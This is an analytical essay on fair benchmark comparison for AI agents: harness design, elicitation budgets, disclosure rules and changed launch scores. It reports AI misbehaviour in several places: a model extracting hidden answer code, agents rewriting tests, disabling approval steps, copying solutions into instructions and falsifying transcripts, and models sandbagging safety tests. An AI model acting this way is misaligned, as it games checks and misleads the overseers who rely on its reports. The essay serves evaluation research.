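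In its 2024 guidelines, METR distinguishes a hint from a leaked answer by whether the same text could serve every task. If a model fails because it doesn't know today's date or how its tools work, evaluators should fix the fault by adding that information to every prompt. They should leave a failure uncorrected when the model lacks a fact needed for one particular task, because that is a real limitation.

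Feedback during a task is harder to classify. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to one task. In one version, the harness told the model whether each answer was correct. That is information about a single task, but a criminal breaking into a computer also finds out whether an attack worked. Someone who asks a model an unsolved scientific question usually gets no such signal. Feedback on correctness can therefore be realistic on a security puzzle but close to leakage on a written exam. McFadyen and colleagues ran their five main benchmarks with and without this feedback, so readers can see how much it contributed.

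### When the claim decides

The remaining failures do not make a score worthless. Meta's 1417 and Astra's 99.9% misled readers only because the developers reported them under the wrong name or compared them with the wrong rivals.

Under the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, evaluators should always grade every model's answers by the same criteria and with the same graders. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. A model's score with a prompt that suits it badly is little evidence of what it could do with a better one. By this standard, a parser that reads one model's answers more generously than another's always makes a comparison unfair, but using a different prompt for each model may be fair.

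*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, which compares four scaffolds on τ-bench, offers a more exact condition. Zhang and colleagues list the decisions that a test is supposed to measure and the decisions that the harness leaves to the model. A claim about the model holds only if the second list includes everything on the first. Otherwise, the tester can either return the missing decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

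Their own benchmark, which measures how well agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service, shows what happens when a tester does neither. The original scaffold retried failed requests, fetched each page of results, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then left those decisions to the model and graded the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0 for two open models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the weakest models, part of the drop may come from trouble writing out the records rather than from bad decisions.

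Under the condition, both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores support the claim that it can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, but only the 62.7% score supports the claim that it can decide what to write down for later.

### When the tests conflict

Suppose a company sells a product with a memory system that its rivals cannot use. The product's benchmark score passes the availability test but fails the equal-effort test. The lead is real for someone buying the product, and removing the memory system to be fair to a rival would hide something the buyer is paying for. But the buyer should compare the product with the rival's product rather than with the rival's model in a plain harness. Someone choosing a model to build a different product needs scores from the standard harness, because the memory system may not come with the model.

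*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by as much as 40 times. Two products with the same score can therefore cost very different amounts to run. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets, which would stop a company from using more compute to raise its score and presenting the gain as a better model.

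A second conflict arises when a program searches for a better scaffold on the same tasks used for the reported score and finds a general instruction that would help many users. The developer can fairly keep the scaffold, but it needs a new score from held-out tasks because luck in the search inflated the original one.

Holding out tasks from a small benchmark makes the result imprecise. A quarter of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks is only about 22. At a success rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/22), or almost 10 percentage points, so the result could not confirm a 5-point gain. Running each task more times would reduce the random variation within tasks, but not the variation that comes from which 22 tasks the developer drew. According to the Network's guidance, the number of tasks in each set usually matters more than the percentage. A developer with too few tasks should test the scaffold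 on a related benchmark, or say that it tuned the scaffold on the reported tasks and not claim a specific gain.

The parser repair creates the opposite problem, since a correct change can come from a biased search. Suppose Alder answers 76 of 100 questions correctly and Rowan 78, but the parser misses six of Alder's correct answers and five of Rowan's, so they score 70 and 73. Alder's developer investigates the low score and fixes the parser errors behind the six missed answers. Alder now leads by 76 to 73, although every correction was right. Fixing the errors that affected Rowan as well makes the scores 76 and 78, which puts Rowan back in front. The tester should therefore keep the repair but search the other models' failures just as hard, since different parser errors may have caused some of them.

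METR did a one-sided search of this kind in early 2026. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two commercial products with METR's own general scaffolds. The measure is a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. METR inspected failures on tasks where the commercial products did much worse, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. The post describes no matching search for tasks where METR's own scaffolds did worse.

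The repair could only help the commercial products, and they still showed no clear advantage. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead in 14.5% for GPT-5. The one-sided search therefore doesn't weaken METR's conclusion that the products are probably no better on these tasks. If the products had come out slightly ahead, the same search would have made the result suspect.

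### Four views of a fair comparison

One view is that every model should run in the same fixed harness, so that developers can't choose a favourable setup and outsiders can repeat the test. The usual objection is that the harness suits some models better than others, as the SWE-Lego results showed. McFadyen and colleagues, who used one shared scaffold, acknowledge that a test that makes models comparable may fail to bring out everything a model can do.

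A fixed test also influences what developers build. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models benchmarking as a game in which an evaluator announces a scoring rule and a developer then chooses what to train. They prove that if a fixed, published set of tasks omits some tasks society cares about, it cannot guarantee that the developer's best choice is also best for society. This holds even if no test question leaks, because the developer can still specialise in the kinds of task the set includes. Drawing tasks at random from a private collection gives the developer a reason to train more broadly.

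The benefit fades as the evaluator publishes the tasks it has used. In the paper's mathematical model, the upper limit on the harm from specialisation is proportional to *m*/(*m* + *N*), where *m* is the number of tasks revealed and *N* is the number of possible tasks. With 1,000 possible tasks and 50 revealed per round, this fraction is about 5% after one round and 23% after six. The proof concerns tasks, but developers have a similar reason to train a model for a harness that never changes. Defenders of the fixed harness can reply that its biases are at least visible, and that its maintainers can fix a poor fit for all models at once.

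Others would test each model at its best. METR comes close to this by choosing a scaffold for each model using a small set of development tasks, so the models get the same procedure but not always the same harness. But tuning has no natural stopping point, and a large company can keep tuning after a small one no longer has the staff to continue. A fixed tuning budget would limit this advantage, but somebody would have to check that companies kept to it. METR's results with Claude Code and Codex suggest that, for some tasks, the choice among competent scaffolds matters too little to justify much of this work.

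Ranking models is still useful, though a more radical view holds that only systems have scores and nobody should rank models at all. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* calls the model's name an incomplete unit of comparison, and the 40-fold difference in token use supports this for anyone who pays for the tokens. But people choose models separately from harnesses. A company that writes its own scaffold wants to know which model to put in it, and a government worried about stolen weights cannot assume that the thief will use the official product. The evidence also supports some conclusions about models. In Liu and Han's experiment, changing the model flipped twice as many results as changing the harness. A model that leads in several different harnesses is probably better for many purposes, even if no single score proves it.

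The most permissive view is that developers may do anything they disclose. It leaves researchers free to experiment and avoids SPEC's long committee work. It assumes that readers can correct a misleading score once they know how the developer obtained it.

### What disclosure can repair

That assumption held for Google's MMLU table, which gave both models' scores under several methods. It held less well for OpenAI's Astra table, whose footnote left out the 62.7%, and failed for Meta's fine print, because nobody had yet scored the released Maverick. Disclosure is sufficient when it gives readers the figures they need to make the comparison the claim suggests, which a description of the harness alone often doesn't do.

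Disclosure also does little to counter selection, because a developer can publish the winning prompt in full without mentioning the 99 that lost, and the prompt alone doesn't show how much luck contributed. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues go further and propose registering the plan before the evaluation starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Evaluators may change the plan but must document and justify each change. Carro and colleagues warn that fact sheets completed afterwards can "wash" questionable practices and give a false sense of quality.

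If the tester had registered a plan to inspect a random sample of every model's failures, readers would have less reason to doubt the later parser repair. But registration offers little protection if the developer runs private trials first and registers only the setup that scored best.

Full records let outsiders check more than a written description does. NIST says that shared transcripts make it easier for third parties to spot cheating and confirm that conditions were consistent. It also warns that published solutions can end up in the training data of later models or reach them during a test. Publishing everything may therefore make later scores less reliable. NIST suggests sharing such material on request.

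### The role of intent

Manipulation usually implies intent, but the Terminal-Bench and Intel cases showed that a score can be invalid even when no one meant to manipulate it. Calling a score invalid is a claim about the evidence and does not accuse anyone, so critics can correct a score without first proving its developer's intent.

Intent matters more for deciding whether to trust a company's other scores. If the company hid solutions deliberately, readers have a reason to doubt those scores too, including any that nobody has checked. Reviewers can look for signs of intent in the pattern of changes, such as the three time limits that OpenBlock lowered.

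Responsibility is less clear when the model breaks the rules by itself. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats. A developer might therefore raise its model's score with an innocent-looking instruction to succeed at all costs, without supplying any answers. Reviewers should check successful runs for cheating, whether or not anyone foresaw this effect.

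### When the dangerous error is a low score

In safety testing, the main concern is a score that is too low. The developer may even benefit from a low score when the test is used to decide whether its model is too dangerous to release.

Several of the seven tests change as a result. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators should use the version of the model and scaffold that scores highest. If a failure has an easy, general fix, they may repair it during the final test, or even count the run as a success. This would be cheating on a leaderboard, but here the aim is to estimate what an attacker could do with a little more work. Evaluators may not lower the total by choosing which runs to exclude or repeat. If the score falls significantly after such changes, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. METR calls these rules informed guesses that it had not yet tested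 in a full evaluation.

Testing on separate tasks still matters because a scaffold fitted to the tuning tasks can do worse on others and so understate the risk. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May 2026, describes how METR now chooses a scaffold and fixes easily corrected failures on a small development set. METR then makes six attempts at each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks for reward hacking and for runs that had too few tokens.

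Token budgets greatly affect measured performance. McFadyen and colleagues gave models budgets between ten and a thousand times the usual ones, summaries of earlier work when the history grew too long, and repeated chances to submit. They applied these simple methods to every model and avoided scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks, so their results are a lower limit on what stronger elicitation could achieve. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, one recent model's time horizon on security tasks rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 4 hours with 50 million. (AISI defines the horizon more strictly than usual, requiring an 80% chance of success.) About 8% of the security tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

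A uniform low budget therefore biases even comparisons between models, because newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. AISI estimated that the trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A government that kept the low budget for consistency would have underestimated both the current danger and how fast it was growing.

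AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the last score shows only the minimum the model can score. On security tasks, AISI found in March 2026 that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, so evaluators have no obvious place to stop. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget, so a larger budget would have added little.

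When a test's scores keep rising, the evaluator has to decide which attackers it is worried about. UK AISI's 2025 protocol notes that malicious users differ in skill, expertise and computing power. A setup with dozens of cooperating agents may be realistic for a foreign intelligence service but irrelevant to a lone amateur. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of matching its elicitation to the resources of the relevant attackers, but criticises the policy for not specifying those resources. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects the cautious option of always working harder at elicitation than an attacker would, because it is probably a poor use of effort. It also gives another reason to work at elicitation, which is that a developer could have altered the model to fail the test while keeping the dangerous ability.

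One objection is that strong elicitation may itself be dangerous. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that evaluators must either miss important capabilities or do public work that makes models more capable. But an evaluator can publish a score and keep its best scaffold private, though outsiders then have to take more on trust. METR found that Claude Code and Codex were no better than its general scaffolds, which suggests that evaluators can elicit much of a model's capability with methods that are already public.

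Strong elicitation does not excuse leaked answers, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. METR (2026) encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

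| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR's standard method counts the attempts as failures, but this may understate what Sol could have done honestly, since a model that takes a shortcut doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without one. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR published all three figures and considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged Sol's abilities partly from the general trend and from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared.

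Outside evaluators often depend on the developer to tell them how to get the best from its model. In its November 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the abilities it expected the model to have and how it had elicited them. A developer that wants a low score on a safety test can share less of this information.

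## What a score report must disclose

OpenAI published its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, soon withdrew it, and put it back online that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page for Fortune magazine. These are five of the figures that moved, in percent:

| Model and test | 3 Sept, 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept, about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept, evening | 5 Sept |
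|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination (lower is better) | 4.2 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination | 12.2 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83 | 80.5 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8 | 78 | 83 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 |

Astra's mathematics score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Claude Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then shrank again. Some of the edits helped other models. The 11.5% for Sol made Astra's improvement look smaller, and TNW notes that two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. By 5 September, all five figures had returned to their original values. That looks more like confusion about which run to print than a steady effort to inflate the results. But the announcement had no change log, so a reader who saw it only once could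 not have known that the figures had changed.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the "exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run" (a checkpoint is a saved version of a model), and that its fixes gave the best estimate of the performance available to users. Noise could explain much of the change in scores. The mathematics scores are consistent with a test of 41 problems, in which case Fable 5.1's fall from 87.8% to 78% would mean only four fewer correct answers. But if a new run can change a score that much, OpenAI should have reported a range. Noise also doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one run with another.

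OpenAI has given conflicting explanations for Sol's score on the vulnerability test. It told Forlini that it might return to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol. But in a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI calls the 5.5% "an artifact of the 300-turn limit", which customers using maximum effort would not face. The table still shows 5.5% beside Astra's 39.0%, a sevenfold improvement. Using 11.5% would reduce that to a little over threefold.

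TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call the practice "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. The return to the original figures counts against that reading. Their stronger criticism is that OpenAI's system card gives "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether 2% or 4.2% is the better estimate.

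Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, while the checkpoint, harness and grading are still changing. His account fits an earlier change to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft OpenAI sent to reporters and 99.9% in the published table. The first figure is Astra's score at maximum effort with OpenAI's memory options, and the second is its score at high effort. Late shifts before a launch do not excuse unexplained changes after publication, and Chen suggests that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

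OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a dated change log. An entry for 22 September records that OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical test because of a misconfiguration. The entry would be more useful if it also gave the old scores and described the misconfiguration.

### Describing the harness

The "Harness Card" that Zhang and colleagues want beside every agent score has seven layers. The last column shows how they filled it in for the most elaborate harness in their experiment:

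| Layer | What the developer discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, network access, time and step limits | 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tool | Tools, their descriptions, error messages | Task-relevant tools, structured errors |
| Context | Length limit, summaries, retrieval, memory | 32,000 tokens, summaries of old steps |
| Scheduling | Main loop, stopping rule, retries | Three tries, return to an earlier state |
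| Observability | Logs and records of each run | Full records |
| Verification | Answer parser, self-checks, tests | Self-checks and output validation |
| Governance | Permissions and human approval | List of permitted tools |

A card like this would have shown OpenBlock's 30-minute limits on Terminal-Bench before anyone ranked the result. But it doesn't require the system prompt, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts at each task or the tasks used for tuning. A complete card could therefore omit Anthropic's advice about "known failure modes" on τ²-bench. Short entries also leave out a lot of detail. "Task-relevant tools" doesn't identify which tools the model had, and Zhang and colleagues needed a 25-row table to specify their three harnesses properly.

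They also ask evaluators to run at least two models in at least two harnesses on the same tasks. This would supply the score missing when each developer tests only its own model in its own harness.

*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, from October 2026, divides the harness into eight components instead of seven. One of them, "operational knowledge", covers standing instructions, which fills the Harness Card's largest gap. The paper also separates the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do without asking. An agent can delete important files without leaving its sandbox, and a report that described only a single "security layer" would not show which control had failed.

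The main addition is a record of changes during a run, since coding agents can now edit their own tools and settings. An agent might rewrite a test to accept unfinished work, give a new tool permission to change files, and then switch off the approval step for that tool. A description written at release would miss these changes. The specification requires five records: what the developer released, which parts may change, the settings at the start of the run, every important change, and the settings and outcome at the end. The record of each change must include the old and new values, who or what requested it, and who authorised it. The agent must not be able to write to the log.

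Such a log could matter for scores, as when ForgeCode's agent copied solutions into its own instruction file on Terminal-Bench. But the specification is still a proposal. According to its worked example, which is based on Claude Code's documentation, Claude Code does not produce any of the three run-level records by itself. The specification's evidence also comes mostly from coding agents.

One of its examples shows why a report should give counts as well as percentages. On a 50-task test of mobile app development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. That sixfold difference came from solving six tasks instead of one.

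### Official guidance, mostly in draft

The US standards agency has published several relevant documents, with different status:

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Web guidance on cheating in agent evaluations | December 2025 | Published advice |
| AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations | January 2026 | Initial public draft |
| AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmarks | February 2026 | Published report |
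| Guide to evaluating AI-driven uplift | November 2026 | Draft open for comment |

NIST's web guidance is the most specific about disclosure. When evaluators cannot share transcripts, because the test is private or the transcripts contain commercial secrets, NIST suggests that they share their settings and the method they used to look for cheating. In one case, NIST's evaluators were running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and they learned of the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. The benchmark's documentation had no clear rule, so NIST also asks benchmark makers to specify which tools and access a model should have.

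Public transcripts can also help people check results years later. The SWE-bench maintainers host records of leaderboard entries, and when users discovered that agents could read future fixes in a project's history, they went back through those records to see which results this had affected. Terminal-Bench requires full traces, which allow the same kind of check. However, agents can falsify transcripts. The portable specification cites an investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, in which agents made some recorded commands differ from the ones they had run. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained such falsification, all of it minor.

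AI 800-2 covers benchmark evaluation from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary practices for voluntary use, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agent evaluations from its guidance and already refers readers to the AI 800-2 draft for questions about scaffolds. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces the November draft, on how much AI adds to what people can do.

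NIST AI 800-3 is finished but narrower in scope. It uses data from 22 models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can separate sources of variation in a score and estimate each question's difficulty. This helps evaluators report uncertainty, but readers cannot tell from it whether a developer picked the best of forty prompts.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is final, and its Safety and Security chapter covers elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate a model. Their methods must minimise the risk of underestimating the model or of the model deceiving its evaluators, and must match both the abilities of people who might misuse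 the model and how the developer expects people to use it. The code's examples include adjusting the computing budget, scaffolds, tools, prompts and further training.

According to the law firm BCLP, signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report describing the risks they identified, their analysis and their safeguards before they put a model on the market. The AI Act separately requires documentation of evaluation methods and results, which the European Commission (2025) covers in the same chapter of the code.

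Few companies fall under these rules. The European Commission limits the chapter to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The chapter's drafters assumed that this would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and may show their compliance in another way. The Commission could begin to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

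The code would do little to make a launch table fairer, because it guards against scores that are too low but not against unequal setups. A developer could comply by using an elaborate scaffold for its own model and sending the details to the AI Office, then publish the score beside a rival's from a plain harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* also finds no common harness record in the laws it examines from Colorado, South Korea and California.

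### What developers disclosed in late 2026

OpenAI's announcement for Astra has 17 footnotes and is fairly detailed about some tests. The table compares what those notes contain with what a reader would need:

| Item | Disclosed | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Full text of the instructions added on FrontierCode, a coding test | Prompts for most other tests |
| Scaffold | OpenAI's own harness on ARC-AGI-3, with two changed settings | What the settings do; the scaffold for Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
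| Attempts | Scores for one and four attempts on SRE-Bench | Number of attempts on most tests |
| Effort | Each score is the highest at any effort level | The level behind each score |
| Omissions | Claude Fable missing from three science tests because it refuses most questions | Reasons for most other blanks |
| Rivals' scores | Source or model version for five tests | Source for most other tests |

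Reporting the best score from several effort levels lets luck raise the score a little, as keeping the best of several prompts does. On ARC-AGI-3, the best level scored 1.3 points above maximum effort. Naming the level would not remove the bias, but it would let readers check whether customers can buy that level and what it costs.

On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra part of the instructions it uses in Codex, such as advice to avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI published the text and said it had not optimised the instructions for the benchmark. This is better disclosure than Anthropic's for τ²-bench, which described the additions without giving their wording. But OpenAI gives no score without the instructions, and its note about them mentions only Astra. Astra beats Sol by 3.9 points on the longer version of the benchmark, and some of that lead may come from the instructions.

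The notes also show that OpenAI treated Anthropic's changes inconsistently. For OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use test, it used Claude's scores from the official settings, without the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic describes in its system card for Fable 5.1. For BenchCAD, a design test, it used Claude scores that reflect three modifications from the same card. Both choices are in the footnotes and may be reasonable, but only the OSWorld 2.0 row clearly compares models on the official test.

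A missing score can matter as much as a reported one, so a report should explain any blank cells. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 67.0 on the Artificial Analysis coding agent index but gives no score for Fable 5.1. TNW later reported that Fable 5.1 led that index with 70. The models came out in the same week, so Artificial Analysis may not have had a Fable 5.1 score ready at launch. A short note such as "not yet tested" would have explained the blank.

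Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complained that that week's releases from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic came with very little information about harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling. The published coding scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was ahead of Astra, with Fable 5.1 far behind both, but the independent index put Fable 5.1 first. The complaint does not apply to OpenAI's best footnotes, but it is fair for rows such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points and no note describes either setup.

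The closest thing to a survey of compliance is the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers' public evaluation reports with the EU code's elicitation rules. It records, for example, whether developers report flexible token budgets or results from several attempts. But it dates from November 2025, when the models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it covers tests for dangerous abilities, not how well developers explain the scores in their launch charts.

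### A disclosure short enough for a chart

A small note under a chart can hold the most important facts. In the example below, two invented models, Rowan and Alder, search 100 programs for hidden security flaws. The chart would show three bars: Rowan at 58% in its developer's harness, Rowan at 34% in the standard harness, and Alder at 40% in the standard harness.

> The scores are averages of five runs on 100 programs, with no program left out. Rowan's runs ranged from 54% to 61% with the developer's harness and from 31% to 37% with the standard harness. Alder's ranged from 37% to 43% with the standard harness. The standard harness has a command line and allows one attempt. The developer's harness adds a debugger and an automatic selector, allows five attempts, and costs 12 times as much per program. All runs used high reasoning effort. The developer compared 40 harness versions on 60 other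 programs and ran only the final version on these 100. Rowan as sold scores 21%. Rowan's developer ran every test and did not tune a harness for Alder. The prompts, settings and run records are at the link. There have been no changes since publication.

This lets a reader calculate that the developer's harness adds 24 points and that Rowan trails Alder by 6 points when both use the standard harness. The line about tuning shows that the 58% is not the best of 40 results on the same programs. The linked page can hold the Harness Card and the exact prompts for rivals and auditors, since few other readers of the chart will want them.

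The ranges show only how much the score changes when the developer repeats the test. The choice of these 100 programs adds a standard error of up to 4.7 points to a score of 34%, and more runs would not reduce it. The note therefore supports the claim that Alder did better on these programs, but a 6-point lead is weaker evidence about programs in general. The note also has to include the number of runs, because a range from fifty runs will usually be wider than one from five.

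### Secrets, private tests and cost

Developers have good reason to keep some of this private, because a rival could copy in a day a prompt or memory system that can take months to build. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* suggests publishing a hash of each private file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An auditor who is allowed to see the original can then confirm that it is the file the developer used. Outsiders still have to trust the auditor.

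Developers usually withhold much more than trade secrets justify. OpenAI could keep every line of a scaffold private and still report the number of attempts, the effort level, the tasks used for tuning and the model's score in a standard harness. None of these would help a competitor much, and the standard-harness score is the most useful to readers.

Private tests are harder to report on because full transcripts would leak the tasks and often their solutions. NIST suggests releasing transcripts for a representative part of the test and withholding the rest. A trusted body could also run the test. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. The programme began in August 2026 with image analysis, so it does not yet help with disputes about coding agents.

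The cost of reruns depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues spent about $216 on model calls for their whole experiment, which tested three models in three harnesses. At the prices ARC Prize recorded for Astra's two best ARC-AGI-3 results, five runs in each harness would cost about $225,000. A university group could not afford that, so requiring it would leave expensive benchmarks to the largest companies, such as OpenAI. A small laboratory could rerun a random sample of the tasks, or report one run and say so. It should not have to meet a stricter standard than OpenAI, whose Astra table gives no rerun ranges.

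### Readers who see one number

Even a complete and accurate note doesn't inform readers who never see it. TNW's launch coverage of Astra, for example, left out OpenAI's footnote about the harness. People close to the test also make mistakes. TNW reports that François Chollet of ARC Prize gave Astra's standard score as 66% in a post, although the official table says 62.7%.

Journalists and customers copy what is in the chart, so the chart has to include any figure they need for a fair comparison. ARC Prize plans to show the results from both harnesses side by side, and SPEC has long required a base score wherever a peak score appears on its site. In the example, the developer should give Rowan's 34% a bar as prominent as the one for the 58%. If a chart comparing Rowan with Alder has room for only one bar per model, it should use the 34%, and the text can give the 58% with a description of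 the harness.
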